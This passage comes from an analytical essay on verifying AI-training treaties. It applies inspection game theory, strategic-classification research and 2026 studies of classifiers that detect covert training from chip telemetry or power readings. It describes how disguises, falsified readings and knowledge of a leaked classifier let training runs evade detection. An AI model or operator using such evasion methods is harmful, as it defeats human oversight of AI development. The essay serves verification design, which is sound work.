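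Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the state has obtained the criteria. The state knows whether it has them and cheats only if it does, even though the average of the two detection rates is 86 per cent, well above the threshold of 2/3. The chance of a violation is therefore 20 per cent, and half of those violations go undetected. The inspector cannot tell beforehand whether the state has the criteria, because a state without them and a state still preparing to use them both appear to comply.

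Secrecy also affects operators that intend to comply, because they do not know which lawful workloads will set off an alarm. Computer scientists have studied this problem with bank loans and school admissions in mind.

### Rules that people adapt to

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys research on algorithms that judge people who can change the data they submit, a problem usually called strategic classification. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit cards to improve a credit score without becoming any more likely to repay. Hardt and colleagues introduced the problem in 2016 as a game in which the decision maker publishes its rule, and each person then works out whether a change is worth its cost. This is the inspector leadership of section 1, with a classifier in place of an inspection rate. According to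 Podimata, Hardt and colleagues showed that for some kinds of cost the decision maker can efficiently compute a near-optimal rule, even though everyone adapts to it, but that this cannot always be done for costs in general.

For example, suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with 6 or more deserve a loan. Anyone can raise their score artificially, and will do so by up to 2 points to get a loan. If the bank sets the bar at 6, everyone with a score of 4 or more gets a loan. If it announces a bar of 8, applicants with scores from 6 to 8 raise them to 8 and pass, while nobody below 6 will raise their score that far. The bank makes no mistakes, but the deserving applicants below 8 waste resources raising their scores.

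Suppose the bank keeps the bar of 8 secret, and applicants believe that it is 7. Those with scores between 6 and 7 raise them to 7, and those between 7 and 8 do nothing. The bank wrongly rejects both groups, which make up 20 per cent of all applicants. If applicants believe instead that the bar is 9, those between 6 and 7 think a loan is out of reach and do not try, so the bank wrongly rejects 10 per cent.

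### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the difference in errors the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with a secret rule − error rate with a public rule.

In the example it is 20 percentage points when applicants guess 7, and 10 when they guess 9. Ghalme and colleagues assume that the decision maker has built its rule for people who know it, and that people in the dark estimate the rule from cases they have seen, such as their friends' loan applications. They then prove that publication gives fewer errors if

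share of people whose result depends on publication > 2 × error rate with a public rule.

The proof starts from the fact that publishing the classifier corrects some results and makes others wrong. The price of opacity is the share it corrects minus the share it makes wrong. The second share can't exceed the published classifier's error rate, because every result in it is an error of that classifier. If the two shares together are more than twice that error rate, the first must be larger than the second, so the price of opacity is positive.

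The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Ghalme and colleagues also note that the price of opacity can be negative, in which case the secret rule makes fewer errors.

They tested the idea on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American site where people lend to each other. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Applicants with few connections on the site fared worst, because they had the least to learn from. If workload classifiers follow the same pattern, secrecy would be hardest on states with no AI industry, which cannot build a similar classifier and study it. The states most able to work out what the classifier looks for are also the most able to carry out a large forbidden training run.

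Ghalme and colleagues show that whenever publishing the rule changes a person's result, the person passes if the rule is public and fails if it is secret. In a treaty, passing means that the classifier accepts a workload as permitted inference, so publishing the classifier would spare some lawful operators a false alarm and let some disguised training runs through. The price of opacity gives equal weight to false alarms and missed training runs, but a treaty body would not.

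Suppose publication removes false alarms from 5 per cent of all cases and lets through violations in another 1 per cent. The price of opacity, meaning the extra error caused by secrecy, is then 4 percentage points. In section 1, a false alarm lowered the inspector's payoff by 1, and a missed violation lowered it by 3 more than a detected one. With these weights, publication is still better, because the false alarms it prevents outweigh the violations it lets through by 5 to 3. Secrecy would be better if missing a violation rather than detecting it were more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

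These models also assume that whether an applicant deserves a loan doesn't depend on the bank's rule. A state, however, considers how likely the classifier is to catch it before deciding whether to train a forbidden model. Publishing the criteria may therefore increase the number of violations as well as the share that escape detection, which weakens the case for publication. The price of opacity doesn't account for the additional violations.

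### Publishing part of the rule

An inspector can publish partial information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the decision maker can truthfully say that its rule is one of several, without saying which. People start with beliefs about the rule, drop the possibilities that the announcement excludes, and then decide whether to change their data.

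In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only people with at least 1.9 are qualified. Passing is worth 1, and raising a score reduces that gain by the size of the increase. The best public rule sets the bar at 2, the top of the scale. Everyone above 1 gains by raising their score to 2, so the 45 per cent of people between 1 and 1.9 pass without being qualified.

Suppose the decision maker says only that the bar is either 1.8 or 2, and people think 1.8 is nine times as likely. Going from 1.8 to 2 would cost 0.2 and raise their chance of passing by only 0.1, so unqualified people stop at 1.8 and fail because the bar is actually 2. People above 1.9 are close enough to 2 for the extra certainty to be worthwhile, so they pass, and the decision maker makes no errors.

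The result depends on people holding a false belief about the bar. If they thought the chance that the bar was 2 exceeded 20 per cent, everyone above 1 would go to 2 and the errors would return to 45 per cent. People who compared results after a few rounds would find out that 1.8 was never enough. This kind of disclosure would work poorly against a government with a team of analysts.

A treaty could make this more robust by publishing a list of workloads that never count as violations and keeping the criteria for everything else secret. Lawful operators could then run only workloads on the list. The list would also show cheaters what to imitate, so the inspector would have to choose workloads that a training run could not easily resemble.

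Bank regulators also have to choose how much to reveal about the models they use in stress tests. These models estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and the regulator requires more capital if the losses would be too large. Leitner and Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, argue that banks game a model they know, but if the model is secret they may avoid socially valuable investments for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making a secret test easier. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be better, for instance when a shortage of capital does little damage. In October 2025 the US Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models behind its stress tests and invite comments on them.

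The same fear could discourage lawful AI work. Suppose a new kind of inference is worth 0.02 to an operator and a false alarm would reduce its payoff by 0.5. The operator goes ahead if it puts the chance of a false alarm below 4 per cent. If the true chance is 3 per cent and the inspector publishes it, the operator proceeds. If the operator doesn't know the true chance and guesses 10 per cent, it drops the idea, even though the treaty was meant to allow it.

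### Measurements on AI chips

In 2026, three groups of researchers published measurements relevant to how much a cheater gains from knowing the criteria. They used different instruments and made different assumptions about what the cheater knows.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to distinguish ML training from other workloads. It uses readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. These readings do not reveal the model or its training data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models to train the classifier. In a test on the pooled data, it classified 30-second windows with 98.2 per cent accuracy, catching 98.9 per cent of the training and raising false alarms on 3.06 per cent of the other workloads.

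The overall accuracy is less useful to an inspector than the other two figures, because it mixes missed violations with false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent per half-minute is much too high for an inspector to act on a single alarm. There are 2,880 half-minutes in a day, so one chip running only lawful inference would set off about 88 alarms daily. An inspector would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone, or raise the alarm threshold and miss more violations.

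Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. They ended with 20 families of disguise. To imitate a cheater with a new idea, they trained the classifier on all the families but one and tested it on the one left out. On average it was right about 92 per cent of the time. It did best against the four families that spread training over several chips, detecting at least 99.6 per cent.

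In the last round they gave the evader the internals of the existing classifier. Its detection rates for the new disguises ranged from 6 to 100 per cent. After they retrained it on some of the disguises from that round, it caught all of those and between 43 and 87 per cent of the rest.

The figures of 43 to 87 per cent therefore describe a cheater who knows an earlier version of the classifier but not the current one. A cheater who knows the current one may do far better, as the 6 per cent figure shows. For an inspector that wants to hide its criteria, frequent retraining may matter as much as keeping the files secure. But the evader had the internals only in the last round, after the multi-chip tests, so it is unclear how well an informed evader could disguise a large run, which needs many chips. The runs also averaged less than three minutes, so the tests do not show whether a disguise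 would keep working for months.

All these results assume the readings are genuine. An operator that controls the software could feed the inspector false ones, and Rahman and Tajdari say a working system needs protected hardware to prevent this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a current probe around a chip's power cables. The inspector can own such a probe but needs access to the hardware.

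They made 930 five-second recordings on a single Nvidia H200, a chip for data centres, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then recorded four disguises on each model and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the model training under three of the disguises. Under the other disguise, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate was 48 to 88 per cent.

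Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for one particular trace of training, which raised detection in the weakest case to at least 98 per cent. They set the rule so that it caused no new false alarms on the recordings they used to tune it. On recordings kept aside for testing, it raised the false alarm rate by about 0.6 percentage points in one version of the test and 2.5 in another. They also designed the rule knowing about this disguise. The result shows that inspectors can detect a disguise they know about, but it is little evidence of how well the rule would work against a cheater who knows the rule.

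In both studies, the main difficulty seems to be new kinds of disguise. Each classifier caught nearly every disguise of a kind it had trained on but did poorly on a kind it had not. An inspector most needs to know about the disguises that a cheater has developed in private. Publishing a classifier encourages outsiders to find and report new disguises, as Rahman and Tajdari invite them to do, but a state that intends to cheat will not report what it finds.

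### When the operator knows everything

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume that the operator knows the detector, its settings, its alarm threshold and the specification of the meter. The inspector's only secret is the random noise in the meter's readings. They search for the regular rhythm that training normally leaves in the power supply of a whole data centre, where the inspector could install a meter without touching the chips.

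If the operator does not try to hide training, the detector catches at least 96 per cent of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Only one of the eight kinds of disguise tested seriously reduced detection. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the readings from a whole day. If a data centre sets off the five-minute alarm 10 per cent of the time, it produces about 29 alarms in a day, while a centre doing only lawful inference produces about 3. These totals are easy to tell apart, even though no single alarm proves anything. At 2 per cent the centre would produce about 6 alarms, which is much harder to distinguish from 3. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for the whole run, the detector caught 87 per cent of the runs under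 the strongest disguise within a day. Under a weaker form of the same disguise, it caught every run within six hours.

The 0.1 per cent applies to one continuous test of any length, provided that false alarms in different windows are independent. If the inspector started a new test every day, a compliant data centre would have a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

In the other 13 per cent of runs (25 of the 200 simulated), the evidence did not build up over time, so longer observation would not have exposed them. This is the persistent blind spot from section 2. Which runs escape detection depends partly on their own properties, so an operator who knew the detector well enough might be able to arrange for its run to be among them. The relevant detection rate would then be close to zero instead of 87 per cent. The inspector therefore has to judge the detector by its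 worst case, in the terms Avenhaus and Okada used in section 1.

The biggest limitation is that all the power readings came from a simulation. Published measurements support its model of training, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real readings. The false-alarm rate is therefore reliable only if real inference resembles their model. Some lawful computing also has a regular rhythm and could set off the alarm.

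The table shows what each result would mean for a cheater with the usual payoffs, if every correct alarm led to a penalty.

| Test | Detection probability | Cheater's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, evader knows the current classifier, worst case | 6% | 1.82 |
| Rahman and Tajdari, evader knows the previous classifier | 43–87% | 0.71 to −0.61 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, weakest case | 48–88% | 0.56 to −0.64 |
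| Gargiulo and Kulp, weakest case with the added rule | At least 98% | −0.94 or lower |
| Kimpson and colleagues, strongest disguise, one day, simulated | 87% | −0.61 |

The threshold of 2/3 falls within both ranges measured on real chips. On this evidence, a classifier whose criteria are known may or may not deter cheating, depending on the disguise. But the payoffs in the table don't include what the cheater loses by using the disguise.

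### When hiding is expensive

Every disguise in these tests that gave a detector serious trouble also wasted computing power or made the training less effective. Rahman and Tajdari's explanation is that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, and the cheater has to do that extra work somewhere.

Let e be the cost of the disguise, in the same units as the other payoffs. If the cheater pays it whether or not the inspector catches the run, cheating brings

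2 − e − 3p,

and the deterrence threshold falls from 2/3 to

(2 − e) / 3.

With e = 0.5 the threshold is 50 per cent, and with e = 1 it is 33 per cent. If e is 2 or more, cheating is not worthwhile even when the inspector never catches anyone. A cheater caught at the start would save most of the cost of the disguise, which makes the threshold somewhat higher. If the cheater saved the whole cost, the threshold would be (2 − e) / (3 − e), or 60 per cent for e = 0.5.

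Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model with and without each of their two hardest disguises. One disguise needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result, or 81 per cent more after careful tuning, and escaped detection for a day in 13 per cent of runs. The other needed 267 per cent more computing and was easier to detect.

Gargiulo and Kulp report that their four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so the same training would take 39 to 226 per cent longer on the chip. With the disguise that was hardest to detect, it would take 51 to 226 per cent longer.

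How much these percentages matter depends on the cost of an ordinary, undisguised run relative to the benefit of undetected cheating. In the running example, let the 2 be that benefit minus the cost of an ordinary run.

| Cost of an ordinary run | Threshold if the disguise adds 93% | Threshold if the disguise adds 267% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 22% |
| 1 | 36% | Cheating never pays |

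The lower rows may be realistic for a company that trains models for profit, because computing is a large part of its costs. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from the model might belong in the top row, where the cost of the disguise makes almost no difference. The states that a treaty most needs to deter are probably the ones that care least about the expense.

Extra computing also takes time, which may matter more to such a state than money. A disguised run that needs 93 per cent more computing takes about 39 weeks instead of 20 on the same chips. If a weekly check has an independent 5 per cent chance of catching it, the chance of detection rises from 64 per cent, just below the threshold, to 86 per cent, well above it. The state can avoid the delay by using more chips, but then it has more chips to hide. An inspector should not rely on power readings alone to reveal them.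 *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that such readings only weakly limit the amount of hidden computing.

There is little evidence on what disguises cost. Kimpson and colleagues trained a model with 30 million parameters on one chip, which is tiny by current standards, and say it is an open question whether the costs would be similar for the largest models. A determined state would also look for cheaper disguises than a few researchers could think of.

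Costs give the designers of a classifier a different target. To deter a cheater who can choose among several disguises, the classifier needs

3p + e > 2

for each of them. Suppose a cheater can choose between no disguise, which the inspector catches 95 per cent of the time, a disguise that costs 0.5 and is caught 60 per cent of the time, and one that costs 1 and is caught 20 per cent of the time. The payoffs are −0.85, −0.3 and 0.4, so an informed cheater picks the most expensive disguise. A cheater who did not know the detection rates might choose one of the others, or give up. If the inspector can improve only one of the three rates, it should raise the 20 per cent to more than 33.

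### Is a leaked classifier a disaster or the normal case?

Rahman and Tajdari call their last round, in which the evader has the classifier, a "disaster scenario for governance". They compare it to a developer that infiltrates the agency, steals the program and designs its training to evade that program. On this view, the ordinary cheater does not know the criteria, so the relevant detection rates are those for unseen disguises, which are over 90 per cent.

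Others regard the informed evader as the normal case between states that distrust each other. Neither state would let a program it cannot examine decide whether it has broken a treaty. Each would demand a copy of the classifier before signing, to check that the program doesn't favour the other side or collect anything it shouldn't, so an evader wouldn't need to steal it. Kimpson and colleagues assume an informed evader in their test.

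Whether a classifier can be kept secret depends on who runs the inspections. A national regulator that monitors private companies can keep its classifier secret, as tax offices do with their audit rules, and companies have to accept it. For a company without spies or a large research staff, Rahman and Tajdari's view seems reasonable. In an international body, inspectors come from the member states and share what they need to do their work. If each of ten states independently has a 5 per cent chance per year of leaking the criteria through a spy or a careless official, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 40 per cent, and the inspector may not find out about it.

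A treaty body should therefore plan for evaders who know the classifier's criteria, and treat secrecy as extra protection. One undiscovered leak is enough to defeat a classifier that deters only while its criteria stay secret. Hiding some criteria can still help when the classifier would deter even with all of them published, because it can force the cheater into more expensive or less effective disguises. Secret criteria also invite attempts to learn them by trial and error, which a later section discusses.

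### A public method and a secret draw

An inspector can also publish the whole method and rely on a secret draw, as in section 1. A cheater who knows the method still cannot tell how to avoid a check, because no items are chosen until the inspector makes the draw.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in the United States, proposes such a system for AI data centres. It works in four steps:

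1. Devices on the network cables of the data centre record the data that goes in and out of the machines.
2. The operator keeps the records and gives the inspector only a digital fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the content, but it would no longer match if the operator changed the record later.
3. The inspector picks some of the records at random and tells the operator which ones.
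4. The operator submits those records to a sealed-off computer that both sides have reason to trust. It examines them, for example by repeating the declared work, and reports only what the two sides agreed in advance.

The operator commits to every record before it learns which ones the inspector will choose, so it cannot alter the chosen records to hide problems.

Suppose a share s of the records comes from a forbidden training run, and a check always recognises such a record. If the inspector draws k records at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is

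1 − (1 − s)^k.

To reach 2/3, the inspector needs 22 records if the run makes up 5 per cent of the total, 110 if it makes up 1 per cent, and 1,099 if it makes up 0.1 per cent. These numbers are the same for a data centre with a hundred thousand records and one with a hundred million. A cheater who knows the formula can lower its risk only by making the forbidden run a smaller part of the centre's work, which slows the run.

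Cankaya takes the condition for deterrence from research on cryptography. The chance of detection times the loss from getting caught must be greater than the expected gain. This is the threshold from section 1 if the loss from getting caught includes the lost benefit of the violation.

The proposal shifts the difficulty to making sure that no chips run off the record, because sampling finds violations only in the records. Cankaya relies on guards, cameras and cabling inspections for this, and describes the paper as a draft meant to attract criticism. The paper acknowledges that a cheater could also build a copy of the whole system and rehearse against it in private. The random draw would still be new each time, but a weakness found in the copy's recording devices would also be present in the real ones.

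An inspector that runs one classifier on every chip all the time has nothing to randomise, but an inspector with several classifiers can choose among them at random, as section 2 suggested. Suppose it has published two classifiers, A and B. One disguise has a 20 per cent chance of being caught by A and a 90 per cent chance of being caught by B, and for another disguise the chances are reversed. If the inspector always uses A, an informed cheater chooses the first disguise and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If the inspector tosses a coin each week to choose the classifier and keeps the result secret, either disguise has a 55 per cent chance of being caught in a given week and an 80 per cent chance over two weeks, provided that each week's check is independent.

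The cheater will look for a single disguise that works against both classifiers, which is likely to take more effort than defeating A alone. If it finds one that is easy enough to use, tossing the coin adds nothing, and the inspector needs a third classifier with different weaknesses.

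## Revealing, concealing or bluffing about detection capability

As noted in section 3, an inspectee may suspect that a secret detection rate is low. The inspector therefore has to consider what the inspectee will conclude from a published rate, from silence or from a claim that nobody can check.

### A strong inspector and a weak one

Suppose a detector is either strong, catching 90 per cent of violations, or weak, catching 30 per cent. The inspector knows which it has. The inspectee knows only the two possibilities and believes the detector is strong with probability b. If a penalty follows every detection, the inspectee's expected payoff from cheating is −0.7 against a strong detector and 1.1 against a weak one.

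If neither kind of inspector reveals anything, an inspectee that averages, as in section 2, expects a detection rate of

0.3 + 0.6b.

This exceeds the deterrence threshold of 2/3 when b is above 0.61. With the payoffs from section 1, an inspector gets 0 if the inspectee complies, −2 for a detected violation and −5 for an undetected one. If the inspectee cheats, the expected payoff is −2.3 for a strong inspector and −4.1 for a weak one.

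| Chance that the detector is strong | If both kinds of inspector stay silent | If the strong inspector proves its rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | The inspectee complies with both | It complies with the strong inspector and cheats on the weak one |
| 50% | It cheats on both | It complies with the strong inspector and cheats on the weak one |

At 70 per cent, the weak inspector bluffs successfully by staying silent and gets 0 instead of −4.1, while the strong inspector gains nothing by proving its detection rate. At 50 per cent, the bluff fails and the inspectee cheats, even though the strong inspector would catch it nine times in ten. The strong inspector then gains 2.3 by proving its rate. Once it does so, the inspectee knows that a silent inspector is weak, and its expected gain from cheating on the weak inspector rises from 0.2 to 1.1.

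While a bluff works, nobody cheats, so there are no missed violations to expose the weak detector. But the bluff can fail suddenly. If a leak or a study showing that similar detectors perform poorly lowers b from 65 to 60 per cent, the inspectee will switch from always complying to always cheating.

### Why silence comes to look like weakness

The idea that silence is a sign of weakness comes from the economics of selling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who knows several facts about the quality of a product. He may withhold any of them or describe them vaguely, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can check what he says or because the law forbids it. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more she buys. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, so he reveals everything that matters to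 her. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose that four inspectors have detection rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, that each can prove its rate at no cost, and that each benefits whenever the inspectee's estimate of its rate goes up.

1. If all four are silent, the inspectee expects the average, 0.6. The inspector with 0.9 does better by proving its rate.
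2. The average of the other three is 0.5, so the inspector with 0.7 proves its rate too.
3. The average of the last two is 0.4, so the inspector with 0.5 also proves its rate.
4. Only the inspector with 0.3 is still silent, and the inspectee knows what its silence means.

The third step requires that an inspector gain from raising an inspectee's estimate of its detection rate even if the estimate stays below 2/3. This is plausible for a treaty with many members, some of which are easier to deter than others. With a single inspectee and the usual payoffs, the inspector with a detection rate of 0.5 has no reason to prove it, because the inspectee would still cheat. If the inspector stays silent, the inspectee expects a rate of 0.4 and also cheats.

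Milgrom's argument is weaker when b is above 61 per cent, because the inspectee then complies without any proof. If the inspectee treats silence as normal, neither kind of inspector publishes, and silence carries no information. If it treats silence as a sign of weakness, the strong inspector has to publish, so only the weak one stays silent and the inspectee's belief is correct. The inspector can't choose between these outcomes, because they depend on what the inspectee expects.

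A single member state that is hard to deter can also make it impossible to bluff the others. A state that would gain 3 from an undetected violation has a threshold of 3/4, so silence deters it only if b is above 75 per cent. If b is 70 per cent, it would cheat when the inspector stays silent. The strong inspector then publishes its rate to deter that state, and the weak inspector can no longer bluff any member.

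People in experiments don't always draw the conclusion Milgrom expects. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had some participants decide whether to disclose information to others. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, as the theory predicts, but without repeated feedback many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they were not told. A state would also get little feedback, because it rarely finds out how good a silent inspector's detector was, but its analysts would probably know the theory.

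### When proof damages the detector

Unlike Milgrom's salesman, who loses nothing by demonstrating his product, an inspector that shows how its classifier works may lose much of its ability to detect, as the tests in section 5 suggest. Suppose b is 50 per cent and proof would lower the strong detector's rate from 0.9 to 0.7. Proof is still worthwhile, because 0.7 is enough to deter. If proof would lower the rate to 0.5, the inspectee would cheat anyway and the inspector would get −3.5 instead of the −2.3 it gets by staying silent, so the strong inspector stays silent. Unravelling then stops at the first step. The inspectee learns nothing from silence, because both kinds of inspector have a reason for it. The loss of detection ability therefore gives the treaty inspector in section 3 the reason for silence it needed, one that also applies to strong detectors. However, silence does not deter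 cheating unless b is already above 61 per cent.

Armed forces have the same problem with what *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls clandestine capabilities. Unlike a new tank, a method of disabling missiles may stop working once the enemy understands which weakness it exploits. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if the country is attacked. The machine can't deter an attack because the Soviet Union hasn't told anyone about it yet.

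In one of Green and Long's cases, the United States was very successful during the 1960s at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. It kept this secret because the Soviets could have responded, for example by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring then told the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it lost. If Green and Long's account is right, the fear that disclosure would destroy the capability was justified.

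The United States hid its methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines more than its intention to target them. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concludes that official American statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to infer that the submarines were targets. But according to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, American efforts to find submarines and mobile missiles succeeded far more often than most analysts believed. Similarly, people could know that a treaty inspector is looking for violations but underestimate its ability to find them.

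Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019/20) that states should not always conceal such capabilities in peacetime, because a rival will not take into account capabilities it does not know about. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the rival can find a countermeasure. The 2017 essay gives an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The programme had no obvious substitute and the Soviets could have repaired the weakness fairly easily, so concealment was the natural choice. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted the radio traffic of Soviet air defences. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing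 their communications would have been expensive for the Soviets.

For a workload classifier, the two conditions favor different choices. An inspector with a second classifier in reserve can safely reveal the first. But a cheater can probably change its disguise much faster than a navy can replace its submarines, so the inspector might need a new classifier soon after each demonstration.

A strong inspector may also want cheaters to underrate it. Lindsey (2018), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that strong states sometimes hide their strength because an uninformed opponent may choose a poor strategy. Similarly, a cheater that thinks a detector is weak may not bother with a good disguise. This helps the inspector only against states that would cheat whatever they knew. Suppose that b is 50 per cent, that proving the detector's strength would lower its detection rate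 from 0.9 to 0.7, and that a share c of states will cheat in any case. The strong inspector's payoff is −2.3 if it stays silent, because every state cheats, and −2.9c if it offers proof. Proof is therefore better unless c is above about 79 per cent. If b is above 61 per cent, silence is better, because the states that can be deterred already comply.

### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A demonstration need not reveal how a capability works. Brodie, in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, noted that a state can often display its strength without disclosing advances in the design or performance of its weapons, although it may be tempted to show them off. Holmes (2020), discussing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, similarly notes that a navy could convince others that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping its missiles' technical data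 secret.

Green and Long describe an apparent success of this kind. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect, but allegedly fed them false information about why. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. The Soviets might have failed even with accurate information, so this doesn't prove that the deception worked.

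A treaty body could not safely copy the second half of this policy, because its alarms are useful only if governments believe them. A government that caught it lying about its classifier would have good reason to doubt its accusations. The body can keep the classifier's method secret, but it has to be truthful about the classifier's effect.

### Claims nobody can check

A weak inspector can claim a 90 per cent detection rate as easily as a strong one. An inspectee that understands this will ignore the claim and keep its earlier estimate of b. Green and Long expect a rival to disbelieve a state that claims, without evidence, that it can find the rival's submarines.

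The inspector could try to back its claim with money, by promising to pay 10 for every violation that it missed and that later came to light. But a weak inspector can make the same promise and never pay, because if the promise convinces the inspectee, the inspectee complies and there are no violations to miss. An inspectee that understands this will not believe the promise from either a strong or a weak inspector. To tell the two apart, it needs evidence of how the detector performs against violations, at a time when nobody may be committing any.

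Appearances are a poor substitute for that evidence. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae in plain view on deck, while American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable, although the American technology was far better. A treaty body with many cameras and a large control room might similarly impress governments without catching many disguised training runs.

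### Inspectors with nothing to show

Unravelling also requires the inspectee to know that the inspector could have produced evidence. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and suggests another model in which she does not know how many facts the salesman has. A treaty inspector may be silent about its detection rate because it has never measured it.

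Suppose that 80 of 100 inspectors have strong detectors, and that half of each kind have measured their detection rates. The 40 that have measured a strong detector publish the result. The 60 silent inspectors include 10 that know their detectors are weak and 50 that haven't measured them, 40 of which have strong detectors. An inspectee facing a silent inspector puts the chance of a strong detector at 40 in 60, or 67 per cent, and complies. The 10 inspectors that know their detectors are weak can conceal this because inspectees can't tell them from the 50 that haven't measured.

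If only 20 of the 100 had not measured their rates, the silent group would consist of 16 known to be weak, 16 unmeasured strong ones and 4 unmeasured weak ones. The chance that a silent inspector had a strong detector would be 44 per cent, and the inspectee would cheat. An inspector that expects a bad result may therefore prefer not to measure its rate. The excuse of not having measured works best in the early years of a treaty, because it is harder to believe that an established inspectorate has never tested its main instrument.

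### Deterrence by doubt

The best-known arguments that secrecy can keep the peace come from studies of weapons. *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (Sobel, 1992) considers two rival countries, each of which would attack if it knew that it had more weapons. While neither knows the size of the other's arsenal, both may hesitate. If they can disclose their arsenals verifiably, a well-armed country will do so to discourage an attack. A country that stays silent then looks poorly armed, so both end up disclosing. The country with more weapons now knows that it would win, and in almost all circumstances it attacks. Before they know how large their arsenals will be, both countries would prefer that verifiable disclosure were impossible.

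*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) borrows the phrase "deterrence by doubt" from a book by Gordon and Trainor to describe the protection that weak countries get from uncertainty about their weapons. Its main example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s, but he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack. Israel, which has never officially confirmed its nuclear weapons, may also benefit from doubt, since open possession could bring sanctions or start an arms race.

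In one model, a small country secretly decides whether to invest in weapons, then chooses whether to admit inspectors. A large country decides whether to attack. Its leader may be someone who would never attack, someone who always would, or someone who would attack only if they thought the small country was unarmed. If inspections always reveal the truth, the small country always invests in weapons, because an unarmed country invites attack. If it can keep the large country in doubt, it may invest less often. The large country can then be better off without inspections, even though its leader sometimes attacks a country that turns out to be armed.

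Unravelling does not destroy this secrecy, because an armed country has a reason to hide its weapons. In the model, a few small countries may have a "crazy" type of government that might share its weapons with terrorists. If a country revealed its weapons when others did not, the large country would suspect its government of being crazy and might attack. Baliga and Sjöström find that there is one equilibrium with full secrecy and another with full disclosure, as with the strong and weak inspectors when b is above 61 per cent.

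Detectors differ from nuclear weapons in several ways. A nuclear weapon still works after its owner reveals it, whereas a classifier may not. Inspectors in the model never make mistakes, so everyone can agree on whether a country is armed. A detection rate, however, depends on the disguise the cheater chooses, so an inspector can prove it only for disguises it has faced. An inspector with a strong detector also has little reason to fear an attack, although members worried about their military secrets might object to an instrument that could detect too much.

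The biggest difference is how secrecy affects investment. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt is useful because it leads the small country to buy fewer weapons. If doubt leads an inspector to invest less in its detector, it weakens the treaty.

Suppose every inspector starts with a weak detector and can secretly replace it with a strong one at a cost of 0.45. An inspector that expects compliance saves the money, while one that expects cheating buys the strong detector, which raises its payoff from −4.1 to −2.3 before the cost. In equilibrium, the inspector buys the strong detector 61 per cent of the time and the inspectee cheats 25 per cent of the time, which gives the inspector −1.03 on average. If the inspector can prove which detector it has, it buys the strong one, the inspectee complies, and the inspector gets −0.45. This is the benefit of leadership from section 1, except that it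 comes from the quality of the detector rather than the inspection rate. A treaty body that has not yet bought a detector should therefore prefer an arrangement that allows proof, even though bluffing looks attractive to an inspector that already has a weak one.

### Blind challenge tests

An inspector needs a way to prove its rate without revealing its criteria. In a blind challenge test, a neutral party commits hidden violations and counts how many the inspector catches. For a workload classifier, it could work like this:

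1. The neutral party prepares a number of disguised training runs that will not produce a usable model, and a larger number of lawful workloads.
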